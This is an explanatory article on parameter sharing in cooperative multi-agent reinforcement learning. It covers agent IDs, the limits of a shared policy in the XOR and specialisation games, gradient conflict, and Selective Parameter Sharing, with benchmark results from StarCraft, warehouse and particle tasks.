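# Parameter sharing, network architecture and the emergence of roles in multi-agent reinforcement learning

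## Shared networks, agent identities and roles

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of how several agents can learn, by trial and error, to act in a shared environment. In its cooperative form, all agents receive the same reward, so a team of robots, vehicles or game characters succeeds or fails together. Each agent needs a policy, a rule that turns its observations into actions, and in modern systems a neural network computes it. A designer can give each agent its own network or have all of them use a single one. Using a single network, called parameter sharing, takes less computation to train and usually leads to faster learning. It also tends to make the agents behave alike, which is a handicap when a team has to divide its work. Much research since 2020 has tried to keep the efficiency of parameter sharing while still obtaining a division of labour, which raises the question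 of whether the resulting roles come from learning or from the designer.

### Cooperative tasks with partial observation

Researchers usually model a cooperative task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. A classic toy problem, Dec-Tiger, has all the parts. Two agents stand before two closed doors, and behind one of the doors is a tiger. At each step an agent can open a door or listen, and listening gives a noisy hint about the tiger's side. Neither agent hears what the other hears. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines the model by these parts:

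- a set of n agents (here two);
- a set of states (tiger on the left, tiger on the right);
- a set of actions for each agent (listen, open left, open right), where one action from every agent makes up a joint action a;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that joint action a turns state s into state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), which returns one number for the whole team;
- a set of observations for each agent (tiger heard on the left, tiger heard on the right), with a function that gives the probability of each joint observation;
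- a horizon, the number of steps before the task ends, or a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

An agent that has heard the tiger on the left ten times in a row has better reason to open the right-hand door than one that has heard it there once. An agent's policy therefore has to depend on its whole history hᵢ of actions and observations. The policy is usually written πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), the probability that agent i takes action aᵢ given its history. The joint policy is the product of the individual policies because the agents choose simultaneously and without consulting each other.

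Even this toy problem has many possible policies. Over three steps, an agent can have 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different observation histories. With three actions available after each, it has 3⁷ = 2,187 deterministic policies. Two agents have about 4.8 million pairs of policies, and a fourth step raises that number to more than 200 trillion. Exhaustive search is infeasible for realistic problems, so learning methods instead adjust the weights of neural networks in small steps.

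Most methods train agents in a simulator, where the learning algorithm has access to every agent's observations and often to the true state as well. After training, each agent acts using only its own history. This approach is called centralised training with decentralised execution. Amato counts parameter sharing as a form of it, since agents that learn separately in the field could not update a common network.

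A team reward does not show which agent earned it. Value decomposition is one answer to that problem. A Q-function estimates the future reward that follows from an action, and Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, approximated the team's Q-function by a sum with one term per agent:

Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Only the sum of the agents' scores has to match the team reward, and the training error flows back through the sum into each score. Each agent can then pick its own highest-scoring action, and together these choices maximise the sum. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes QMIX, which replaces the sum with a small mixing network whose weights cannot be negative, so a rise in one agent's score never lowers the team's. Each agent's own best action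 is therefore still part of the best joint action, but the team value can depend on the individual scores in more complicated ways than a sum allows.

### Separate weights, shared weights and agent IDs

The designer has to decide which agents use which weights, whatever the learning algorithm. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compares the standard arrangements. In the table, θ is a network's weights and oᵢ is what agent i has observed.

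| Arrangement | Abbreviation | How agent i chooses its action | Weights for a team of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | NoPS | aᵢ ∼ π(oᵢ; θᵢ) | 325,290 |
| Full sharing | FuPS | aᵢ ∼ π(oᵢ; θ) | 32,529 |
| Full sharing with agent ID | FuPS+ID | aᵢ ∼ π(oᵢ, idᵢ; θ) | 33,169 |

Without parameter sharing, each agent has its own network and learns only from its own experience, while with full sharing all agents use and update one network. An agent's ID is normally a one-hot vector, with a one in the agent's position and zeros elsewhere, so agent 3 of ten has the ID 0010000000.

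The counts are a worked example for the kind of network that Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) gave their agents in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*. It has a fully connected layer, a recurrent layer of 64 units that carries a memory from step to step, and a second fully connected layer with one output per action. If an observation has 100 numbers and the agent has 17 actions, the first layer has 100 × 64 + 64 = 6,464 weights, the recurrent layer has 24,960 and the last layer has 64 × 17 + 17 = 1,105. Ten separate networks need ten times as many weights. The ID adds ten inputs with 64 connections each, or 640 weights, which makes a single network 2% larger.

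Sharing a network here mainly reduces the experience needed for training. It also saves memory, but networks of this size are tiny. A shared network learns from ten agents' data in every episode, whereas each separate network learns only from its own agent's data.

### How sharing became the default

The idea predates deep learning. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents that share learned policies learn faster but have to communicate. In the experiments, hunters chased randomly moving prey in a grid world, and their policies were tables of values. When two hunters used and updated the same policy, it received twice as many updates per step, and the pair converged much sooner than two independent hunters. Tan reports the same final performance for both arrangements. Each hunter in this test could catch the prey alone, so the pair had no need to divide the work.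 Tan also limited policy sharing to homogeneous agents.

Neural networks increased the memory and computation needed for separate policies. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2017) compared parameter sharing with two alternatives. The first was a central controller that maps all agents' observations to all their actions. Eight agents with five actions each have 5⁸ = 390,625 joint actions. A controller that picks each agent's action separately needs only 40 outputs, but the space of joint observations still grows exponentially with the number of agents. The second alternative was to train a separate policy for each agent, which makes it easier for agents to take on specific roles. But these agents do not pool their experience, and the memory and computation they need grow with the size of the team.

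In a pursuit game with eight pursuers on a 16 × 16 grid, separate policies and the shared policy both beat the central controller. Gupta and colleagues chose sharing for most of their work because it scaled best. The pursuers had to surround an evader on four sides, and the shared policy learned to split larger groups into teams of four. So one network can roughly divide a team, at least where the agents' positions differ.

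Chu and Ye (2017), in *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, claimed that sharing among N agents makes learning nearly N times faster, provides more varied training samples, and requires nearly N times less memory for the networks. But in their experiments, the version that shared everything only roughly matched separate networks in a two-agent foraging game, and it did poorly in a task where walkers carry a package together and do not all receive the same reward. A version that shared the policy but kept a separate value network for each agent did well in both.

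Sunehag and colleagues shared weights for a different reason, to address a "lazy agent" problem they had found in centrally controlled teams. Once one agent has learned something useful, its partner's exploration mostly lowers the team reward, so the partner learns to do little. Shared weights help because they make the team *agent invariant*. For any reordering p of the agents, π(p(h)) = p(π(h)), so two agents that exchange histories also exchange actions. An agent therefore cannot be idle in a situation where its partner would be active. For tasks that need specialised roles, Sunehag and colleagues added "role information", a one-hot ID attached to every observation. Agents then have identical policies only when they have the same ID.

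In *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Terry, Grammel and colleagues trace the use of agent IDs in shared networks to Foerster and colleagues and, a year later, Gupta and colleagues. By 2019, combining a shared network with agent IDs was common practice. Samvelyan and colleagues did so in their StarCraft experiments to speed up learning, and they published PyMARL, an open-source framework that implements QMIX and other standard algorithms.

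In principle, a shared network can represent a different policy for each agent if it receives the agent's ID as input. Terry and colleagues prove this by tagging each observation o with the agent's number, so that agent 1's observation (o, 1) always differs from agent 2's observation (o, 2). They then define a single policy, π((o, i), a) = πᵢ(o, a), which can reproduce any set of individual policies, including the best one. They describe the result as convergence to optimal policies, but the argument only establishes that a suitable policy exists, not that training will find it. In practice, shared networks with IDs often learn similar behaviour for all agents.

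### Different bodies and identical bodies

In some teams, the agents differ from the start in their bodies or goals. A medic that can only heal and a soldier that can only shoot will do different things under almost any training scheme. Sharing a network between them is mostly a matter of making their observations and action outputs the same size. Terry and colleagues pad the shorter observations with zeros, give the network enough outputs for the agent with the most actions, and let the other agents ignore the extra outputs.

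Other teams consist of identical agents that still do best if they act differently. Terry and colleagues call agents homogeneous if reordering them does not change the game. Such agents have the same actions, observations and rewards, and the outcome depends on which actions occur, regardless of which agent takes them. The task does not assign roles to particular agents, so something has to break the symmetry before the agents can act differently. It may be an ID, a difference in what the agents observe, a random draw when they choose actions, or different initial weights.

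Roles emerge less easily when all the agents have identical bodies, but this case is also more informative. When bodies differ, the task's designer has already decided much of the division of labour.

### Roles, behavioural diversity and specialisation

In *ROMA*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020) define a role as "a comprehensive pattern of behavior, often specialized in some tasks". They motivate the idea with Adam Smith's pin factory, where making one pin takes up to eighteen different tasks. A single shared policy would have to represent the skills for all of them. Training separate policies would waste effort, because some workers do similar jobs from time to time and could learn from each other. Under this definition, several agents can have the same role at once, and an agent can change roles during a task.

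*Behavioural diversity* is how far the agents' action choices differ when they have the same observations. Tessera and colleagues measure it with a quantity called System Neural Diversity (SND), an average over all pairs of agents and over a set O of recorded observations:

SND = 2 / (n(n − 1)|O|) × Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Σₒ D(πᵢ(o), πⱼ(o))

Here D is a distance between two probability distributions over actions. The observations must be the same because, as Chu and Ye point out, agents with one policy can behave differently whenever their local observations differ. Suppose two soldiers share one network and have no ID, and one retreats because it is wounded while the other advances because it is healthy. Their behavioural diversity is still zero, since the healthy soldier would also retreat if it had the wounded one's observations.

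*Specialisation* is a stronger condition. It requires a lasting division of the task in which agents do different parts and cannot be swapped without loss. In the formal version by Tessera and colleagues, the optimal joint policy contains at least two distinct individual policies, and permuting them never raises the expected return and lowers it unless the policies are symmetric. In football, for example, a team whose goalkeeper used the striker's policy would concede more goals. Homogeneous agents, however, are interchangeable by definition, so they can exchange entire policies before the start without loss. They lose return only if they exchange parts midway through the task, or if one agent copies another and leaves its own part undone.

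Several methods for producing roles turn these notions into training objectives using two quantities from information theory. The *KL divergence*, D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), measures how far one probability distribution p departs from another, q, and is zero only when the two are identical. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information between role and behaviour is high if an observer could tell an agent's role from its behaviour, and zero if every role leads to the same behaviour.

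A *hypernetwork* is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Given an agent's ID or role as input, one shared hypernetwork can produce a separate policy network for each agent or role. QMIX uses hypernetworks to compute the weights of its mixing network from the state of the game.

### StarCraft and football as test beds

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Samvelyan and colleagues left out the game's economy and assigned a separate agent to each allied unit, while the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. A unit can see up to a distance of 9 but shoot only up to a distance of 6, so it has to move before it can attack. It cannot distinguish a teammate that is out of sight from a dead one. The team earns reward for damage, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning, all scaled so that the maximum is about 20.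 Researchers mainly report the share of test battles the team wins. Amato regards SMAC as nearly fully observable, which makes it a better test of coordination than of coping with hidden information.

*SMACv2* (2022), which introduces a successor to the SMAC benchmark, divides SMAC's 14 maps into symmetric battles, asymmetric battles with extra enemy units, and "micro-trick" battles that require a specific manoeuvre. In one micro-trick battle, six melee units must block a narrow corridor against twenty-four attackers.

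Two asymmetric maps with teams of ten illustrate the difference between mixed and identical agents. On MMM2, 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders and 7 Marines face 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders and 8 Marines. The Medivac heals and cannot attack, so unit type determines part of the division of labour. On 10m_vs_11m, ten identical Marines face eleven, so any division of labour among the ten must come from something other than unit type.

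In the 2019 results, QMIX with a shared network and agent IDs won a median of 97% of battles on 10m_vs_11m and 69% on MMM2. The simpler additive method of Sunehag and colleagues also reached 97% on the first map but only 1% on the second. A hand-written rule that sends the whole team to attack the nearest enemy won 12% and 0%. Full sharing with IDs therefore leaves later methods little room to improve the final win rate on 10m_vs_11m, where the units are identical, though they may still learn faster.

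In Google Research Football, a three-dimensional football simulator that Google researchers released in 2019, each agent controls one player and chooses among 19 actions, which include running in eight directions, passing and shooting. The simulator offers full matches and short "academy" scenarios, such as three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper. The simplest reward is +1 for a goal scored and −1 for a goal conceded, so a team can play for a long time without any signal of how well it is doing. The attackers all have the same actions available, and the one who makes the decisive pass could equally have taken the shot.

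## The specialisation game: why agents with one network act alike

Agents that share a network can fail to divide their work for two reasons. The network may be unable to represent different behaviour for different agents, whatever its weights, or it may be able to, but training does not find the right weights. An extra input can fix the first problem, while the second calls for a different network or a different way of learning. Small games with a known best score help to distinguish the two.

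### The limit on a single policy

Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 once, without observing anything. They earn a reward of 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) call this the XOR game in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Agents with separate policies can earn the reward every time, since one can always choose 0 and the other can always choose 1.

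If both agents use one policy without IDs, each plays 0 with probability p, independently of the other. The chance that agent 1 plays 0 and agent 2 plays 1 is p(1 − p), and the opposite outcome is just as likely, so the expected reward is 2p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. A deterministic policy earns nothing, because both agents make the same choice. More training or a larger network cannot raise the expected reward above 1/2, because the bound holds for every value of p.

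Tessera and colleagues use a milder version, the Specialisation Game, which pays 1 for different actions and 0.5 for matching ones. If α is the probability of playing 0, a shared policy earns

0.5α² + 2α(1 − α) + 0.5(1 − α)² = 0.75 − (α − 0.5)²

This can never exceed 0.75, while separate policies can earn 1.

The loss can be much larger in bigger teams. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider an even number n of agents that earn a reward of 1 only if the first half play 0 and the second half play 1, or the reverse. A shared policy achieves at most 2/2ⁿ of the best possible reward, which is 1/512 for ten agents. The game is unusually harsh because it fixes which agents must choose the same action. If any even split counted, ten agents choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability would succeed about a quarter of the time.

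### Several equally good solutions

The XOR game has two best joint actions, (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the rules favour neither. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the general problem that arises when each agent independently picks its part of some best joint action. The resulting combination may not be a best joint action, and in certain games it can be arbitrarily bad. Agents generally need a shared convention for breaking ties or a shared source of randomness.

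Agents with separate networks settle on a convention by chance. Their initial weights make one agent slightly more likely to play 0, and training strengthens that tendency. Fu and colleagues prove that policy-gradient learning, which adjusts action probabilities directly, can reach an optimal solution of the XOR game with separate policies. The initial weights can strongly affect which solution it reaches.

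Value decomposition, the approach behind QMIX, also causes problems here because it cannot represent the XOR payoffs, even with separate networks. It requires each agent's highest-scoring action to be part of every best joint action. If agent 1's scores favour 0, then (1, 0) must rank below (0, 1), although both earn 1. If neither agent's scores favour an action, all four joint actions rank equally, although two of them earn nothing. When Fu and colleagues trained such methods on data from the agents' own play, the methods found one of the two solutions but assigned wrong values to other joint actions.

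To cover every solution with one policy, Fu and colleagues let the agents choose in turn. Each agent receives the actions already chosen in that step, so the joint policy becomes

π(a₁, a₂) = π(a₁) π(a₂ | a₁)

This is an *auto-regressive* policy, which uses the same factorisation that language models use to produce text word by word. In the XOR game, agent 1 can choose its action by tossing a coin, and agent 2 can take the other action. The pair then always earns 1 and plays each solution half the time.

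The advantage is clearer in the *permutation game*, where n agents choose among n actions and earn 1 only if all their choices differ. Four agents have 4⁴ = 256 joint actions, of which 4! = 24 earn the reward. If they draw actions independently from one shared policy, they succeed at most 24/256 of the time, or about 9%. Separate policies can succeed every time, but the ones Fu and colleagues trained always settled on a single arrangement, while the auto-regressive policy learned to use all 24.

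It did so with shared weights and no agent ID, because the earlier agents' choices break the symmetry. However, agents have to broadcast their actions before their teammates can move, which ordinary decentralised execution does not allow. Learning is also slower, particularly in large teams. The extra coordination produced some unusual behaviour in StarCraft. Two Marines facing one enemy learned to stand still and fire alternately. The enemy moves towards whichever Marine is attacking it, so it jittered between them until it died. Marines with independent policies kept moving to stay at a safe distance.

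A shared random signal requires less communication. Lee, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*, study policies trained from recorded data, and in one variant all agents read the same random signal before acting. In the XOR game, the signal could be a coin flip, with heads meaning (0, 1) and tails (1, 0). The two agents must still respond differently to the same flip, which they can do in this variant because each has its own network. Two copies of one policy without IDs would respond to heads with the same action probabilities, so the limit of 1/2 would still apply.

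### How agent IDs remove the limit

Terry and colleagues proved that a shared policy can represent any set of individual policies if each observation includes its agent's number. In the XOR game this number is the only input, and the rule "play 0 if the number is 1, play 1 if the number is 2" earns the full reward.

This proof treats the policy as a table with a separate entry for each tagged observation, so a designer could change agent 1's entry without changing agent 2's. A large enough neural network can approximate any such table, but it has no separate entries. Most of its weights affect the output for many inputs, so an update made for agent 1 can also change what agent 2 does. IDs therefore allow a shared network to represent a different policy for each agent, but they don't remove this interference.

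### Results from training

Tessera and colleagues tested this with two games in which n agents each choose one of n actions. In the Specialisation Game, k agents that choose the same action each earn 1/k, so the team's average reward is the number of distinct actions chosen divided by n. In the Synchronisation Game, they each earn 1/(n − k + 1), which is 1 if the whole team chooses the same action and 1/n for an agent whose action no other agent chose.

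An episode lasts ten steps, and at each step every agent observes everyone's previous actions. Tessera and colleagues trained the agents for 10,000 steps with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that follows them. The table gives the average evaluation reward over ten runs with different random seeds. The last column gives the expected score of agents that choose uniformly at random, calculated from the payoff formulas.

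| Game | Agents | No sharing | Full sharing | Full sharing with agent ID | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Specialisation | 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Specialisation | 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Specialisation | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Synchronisation | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Synchronisation | 4 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
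| Synchronisation | 8 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Synchronisation | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

With full sharing and no IDs, the specialisation score is 1/n at every team size, so all the agents took the same action. This is well below the representation limit, which such a policy reaches by playing randomly. With sixteen agents, random play would have earned 0.64 instead of 0.06. A score of exactly 1/n arises if the policy has become deterministic or if the evaluation always takes the most probable action. Either would also guarantee a perfect synchronisation score, whichever action the agents took.

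Separate networks have the opposite tendency. Because their initial weights differ, their agents spread over the actions even without training, and training seems to have added little in either game. With sixteen agents, their specialisation score of 0.64 equals that of random play, though it is well above the shared network's 0.06. Their synchronisation scores also match random play from four agents upwards. Training may have added little partly because the separate networks were small. Tessera and colleagues kept the total number of weights roughly equal, so with sixteen agents each separate network had about 1,100 weights and the shared one had 17,488.

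The network with IDs could have represented a perfect solution to either game by assigning a different action to each ID in the Specialisation Game and ignoring the IDs in the Synchronisation Game. But with sixteen agents its specialisation score was 0.13, or about two distinct actions across the team. It did worse than random play at every team size. In the Synchronisation Game, the IDs lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.14.

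IDs did work in a one-shot version of the games, where agents have no previous actions to observe. In that version, the shared network with IDs stayed near the best possible score in both games, with teams of up to 32 agents. The difficulty appears when the network has to process an ID and an observation together.

### How gradients conflict

Tessera and colleagues attribute the failure largely to gradient conflict, meaning that different agents' updates push the same weights in opposing directions. It arises as follows:

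1. For each agent i, the learning algorithm computes a gradient gᵢ, the direction in which a small change to the weights would most improve that agent's result.
2. A shared network has only one set of weights, so the algorithm adds the gradients up and takes one step of size η along the sum.
3. For a small step, agent i's result changes by about η(‖gᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩). The squared length ‖gᵢ‖² is the benefit from the agent's own gradient. Each inner product ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ is the help or harm from another agent's.
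4. If the inner products are negative enough, the step makes agent i worse off. Even when the total stays positive, part of the agent's update has cancelled out.

The standard measure of conflict between two agents is the cosine similarity of their gradients, ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖). It is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Because it divides by the gradients' lengths, it compares only their directions.

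A stripped-down case shows why adding an observation matters. Two agents with IDs e₁ and e₂ receive the same observation o. A single-layer policy chooses between actions A and B, and at the start both are equally likely. Agent 1 needs to learn A and agent 2 needs to learn B. The gradients that make those actions more likely are g₁ = ½(o, e₁) and g₂ = −½(o, e₂), and their cosine similarity is

−‖o‖² / (‖o‖² + 1)

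If o contains two previous actions in one-hot form, ‖o‖² = 2 and the similarity is −0.67. With sixteen previous actions, the similarity is −0.94. Without an observation, it is exactly 0 because the agents' IDs feed into different weights.

The sum of these two gradients is ½(0, e₁ − e₂). The updates to the observation's weights cancel, while the ID weights move in the right direction, so learning can continue even though most of each gradient is wasted. REINFORCE, however, estimates gradients from sampled actions and rewards, so the cancellation is imperfect and leaves noise in the observation's weights. A network with hidden layers also mixes the ID with the observation, which makes it harder to change one agent's behaviour without affecting another's.

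### Removing the observation

To test the explanation, Tessera and colleagues trained a shared policy that receives only the agent's ID. In the Specialisation Game, it beat the policy that receives both the observation and the ID at every team size. This included teams of two and four agents, where the observation is small, so the number of inputs is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The agents' gradients were nearly at right angles with the ID alone, but their cosine similarities were negative with both inputs.

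The experiment fits the conflict account but does not settle it. Negative similarity is expected whenever agents need different responses to the same input, so finding it does not prove that it prevented learning. The ID-only policy also had an easier problem, because it never had to learn to ignore previous actions, which are irrelevant to a fixed division of actions. Its network was also smaller, with 2,128 weights for sixteen agents, compared with 18,512 for the network that received both inputs. A stronger test has to keep the observation while reducing the conflict, which the hypernetwork proposed in the same paper is meant to do.

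Gradients at right angles do not harm one another, but a shared step makes only weak progress along each of them. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which studies a single agent that learns several phases of a task with one network, calls this "gradient dilution". If M gradients have equal length and are all at right angles to one another, each has a cosine similarity of only 1/√M with their sum, or 0.25 for sixteen gradients. In the paper's experiments, similarity fell at close to this rate, which points to dilution as the main bottleneck in that setting.

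Other work on multi-agent networks finds conflict elsewhere. *GradPS* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies "futile neurons", whose updates from different agents cancel out, and links them to slow learning and a lack of diversity. *HPS* separates each gradient into a part that rotates a neuron's weight vector and a part that changes its length, and finds that the agents' gradients largely agree on the rotation but conflict on the length. If that holds generally, much of what a shared network learns is useful to all the agents, and splitting the network into separate parts would discard updates that agree.

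### What the toy games leave out

All agents in these games receive the same observation at every step, which is the worst case for a shared policy. In most tasks, agents are in different places and see different things, which is why the pursuers trained by Gupta and colleagues could split into groups without IDs.

IDs can also work alongside observations in more realistic tasks. In Bridge, a small grid game by Fu and colleagues, two agents start at opposite ends of a bridge that only one can cross at a time. One has to step aside, but the situation looks the same from both ends. Full sharing without IDs scored −0.64. Separate networks and a shared network with IDs both reached the best possible score, −0.48.

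In StarCraft, Fu and colleagues trained all three arrangements with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. These are the median percentages of battles won on three maps:

| Map | No sharing | Full sharing | Full sharing with agent ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m (five identical Marines) | 44 | 35 | 89 |
| 10m_vs_11m (ten identical Marines) | 78 | 87 | 97 |
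| MMM2 (ten units of three types) | 13 | 92 | 91 |

IDs helped greatly on the map with five identical Marines and made almost no difference on MMM2, where the units already differ in type. The low scores for separate networks on MMM2 are probably due to how little data each one receives. In football, which has fewer agents, separate networks roughly matched or beat a shared network with IDs in five of six scenarios. Fu and colleagues recommend always including agent-specific information, and trying separate networks when the team is small. The failure of IDs in the Specialisation Game came from using small networks and a basic learning method in a game where the observation was of no use, so it is not a general rule.

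The toy games also leave out most of the benefit of sharing. Choosing an action in them takes no skill, so agents have little to learn from one another's experience. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) compared shared and separate networks across nine algorithms. Sharing raised average returns in every environment except the matrix games, where a small table of payoffs sets the reward, as in XOR. The average gains did not look statistically significant, but some individual gains did, and gains tended to be larger where rewards were rare.

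The games also do not test specialisation in the strict sense, because the agents could swap actions from one step to the next without lowering their score, as long as all their actions remained different. A high score shows that the agents can behave differently, but not that they have formed lasting roles.

The Synchronisation Game matters as much as the Specialisation Game because agents also need to be able to act alike. Testing specialisation alone would make separate networks look like the best arrangement, even though they did no better than chance in either game with sixteen agents. It would also favour a method that simply made agents behave differently. With sixteen agents, agent IDs raised the specialisation score by 0.07 but lowered the synchronisation score by 0.45.

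## SePS: grouping agents before training

Many teams contain some agents that should act alike and others that should not. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that run a restaurant. Cooks can learn from each other how to chop ingredients, but little of that helps a waiter. Selective Parameter Sharing (SePS) divides N agents into K groups and gives each group its own network, as a compromise between full sharing and no sharing.

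SePS works out the groups from a sample of the agents' experience before reinforcement learning starts, so the designer does not have to specify them, for example by saying which robots are cooks. The groups then stay fixed during training.

### How SePS finds the groups

SePS treats two agents as alike if the environment responds to them in the same way, so that the same observation and action lead to the same rewards and next observations. Unlike in a Dec-POMDP, each agent may have its own reward. The procedure has five steps:

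1. All agents take random actions, and SePS stores their transitions. A transition consists of an observation oₜ, an action aₜ, a reward rₜ and the next observation oₜ₊₁.
2. An encoder network receives an agent's ID, i, and nothing else. It outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over an encoding z, which has five numbers in the experiments.
3. A decoder network receives a sample of z together with oₜ and aₜ, and predicts rₜ and oₜ₊₁. All agents use the same encoder and decoder.
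4. The k-means algorithm sorts the agents into K clusters by the means of their encodings. It assigns each agent to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
5. Each cluster receives one policy network, which its members use and update together.

The encoder and decoder form a variational autoencoder, a model that learns a compressed description of its data. Leaving out a constant, SePS trains them to maximise

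E[log p(rₜ | oₜ₊₁, aₜ, oₜ, z) + log p(oₜ₊₁ | aₜ, oₜ, z)] − D_KL(q(z | i) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | i) is the encoder's distribution for agent i, and the expectation is over z sampled from it. The first two terms reward accurate predictions. The KL divergence pulls every agent's encoding towards a common distribution p(z), which penalises differences between agents. Christianos and colleagues multiplied this penalty by 0.0001, so differences that improved the predictions could easily outweigh it.

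SePS gives oₜ and aₜ to the decoder but not to the encoder, so z cannot describe the current situation. An ordinary autoencoder would compress the whole transition, and its z would mix information about the agent with information about the situation. The SePS decoder does not receive the agent's ID and uses the same weights for every agent, so z is its only source of information about the agent beyond what the observation and action already reveal.

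Suppose a red agent and a blue agent make the same move from the same place, and the red one gets a reward of −1 while the blue one gets −3. If both colours are equally common, a decoder without z minimises its squared error by predicting −2, which is wrong by 1 every time. An encoding that separates red from blue removes this error. Separating two red agents would not improve any prediction, so training does not push their encodings apart.

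The grouping stage needs orders of magnitude less data than reinforcement learning, and the data can be reused later to train the policies. In every environment and training run that Christianos and colleagues tested, the clusters matched the agents' true types.

### Agents that cannot see their own colour

The simplest test is blind-particle spread. Each agent has to move to the landmark of its own colour, but it cannot see its own colour or any other agent's. The reward gives constant guidance, so an agent with its own network only has to learn to approach one particular landmark. A fully shared network without IDs gets no information about which landmark an agent needs, so it learns to send agents to a compromise position between the landmarks.

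Christianos and colleagues tested a shared network with IDs on ten agents and between one and eight colours, in a harder variant where each colour group also has a different observation space, as if the groups carried different sensors. Although the network had all the information it needed, its performance fell sharply once there were three or more colours.

One possible reason is that the network was too small to hold several policies. Christianos and colleagues therefore increased its size roughly in proportion to the number of colours, from two layers of 128 units for one colour to two layers of 401 units for eight. The larger networks still did not learn the task. Christianos and colleagues conjecture that interference between the agents' updates caused the failure, rather than a lack of capacity.

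The experiment makes it unlikely that the shared network simply had too few weights, but its evidence for interference is indirect because it did not measure gradient conflict, which Tessera and colleagues later did. The different observation spaces also account for much of the difficulty. With 30 agents and five colours, the shared network with IDs scored −547 in the ordinary task and −948 in the harder variant, while SePS scored −372 and −374. Scores closer to zero are better.

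Results with unequal groups also fit the interference account. When Christianos and colleagues changed the sizes of the five colour groups from six agents each to 2, 2, 2, 15 and 9, the score of the shared network with IDs fell from −547 to −722, while separate networks and SePS scored about the same as before. The shared network's score probably fell because the two large groups supplied most of the updates to the shared weights, at the expense of the small ones.

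### Where separate networks do worse

In the coloured warehouse, robots deliver shelves to a goal. Each robot belongs to one of two colour groups, which have different sets of actions, and earns a reward of 1 only for delivering a requested shelf of its own colour. It sees only the 3 × 3 area around it. A robot that acts at random rarely completes a delivery, so rewards are scarce early in training.

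Christianos and colleagues also ran experiments on level-based foraging, where agents with different skill levels collect food, and on the StarCraft map MMM2. The table gives the highest evaluation returns, with standard deviations across training runs.

| Task | No sharing | Full sharing | Full sharing with agent ID | SePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind particles, 30 agents, 5 colours | −401 ± 20 | −1,438 ± 68 | −547 ± 30 | −372 ± 7 |
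| Blind particles with different sensors, 200 agents, 4 colours | not feasible | −6,825 ± 116 | −4,086 ± 4 | −2,523 ± 276 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots | 2.93 ± 2.25 | 0.57 ± 0.28 | 2.42 ± 3.52 | 7.03 ± 3.72 |
| Warehouse, 8 robots | 0.28 ± 0.28 | 0.55 ± 0.40 | 10.35 ± 8.65 | 20.88 ± 1.15 |
| Warehouse, 16 robots | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 1.03 ± 0.64 | 21.30 ± 15.13 | 32.27 ± 3.16 |
| Foraging, 12 agents | 0.91 ± 0.05 | 0.83 ± 0.02 | 0.91 ± 0.05 | 0.97 ± 0.03 |
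| MMM2, 10 units | 72.32 ± 15.00 | 128.75 ± 18.37 | 168.39 ± 29.99 | 179.45 ± 7.11 |

Separate networks did well with the blind particles but learned almost nothing in the larger warehouses. A robot with its own network can learn only from its own deliveries, which are rare at first. In the sixteen-robot warehouse, SePS trained one network for each group of eight, so a delivery by any member of a group improved the policy all eight shared. Full sharing pooled more experience, but it gave robots of both colours the same policy.

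IDs partly solved this problem, but not reliably. A standard deviation of 15.13 around a mean of 21.30 suggests that some runs learned the task well and others barely learned it.

On MMM2, even full sharing without IDs scored higher than separate networks, 128.75 to 72.32. The maximum is about 200, because the score is the sum of the returns of ten units that each receive the team's reward. Christianos and colleagues suggest that sharing does better here because the units mostly need to act alike, for example by attacking the same enemy, and because it may help agents work out what each of them contributed to a common reward. Fu and colleagues also found that separate networks did much worse on this map.

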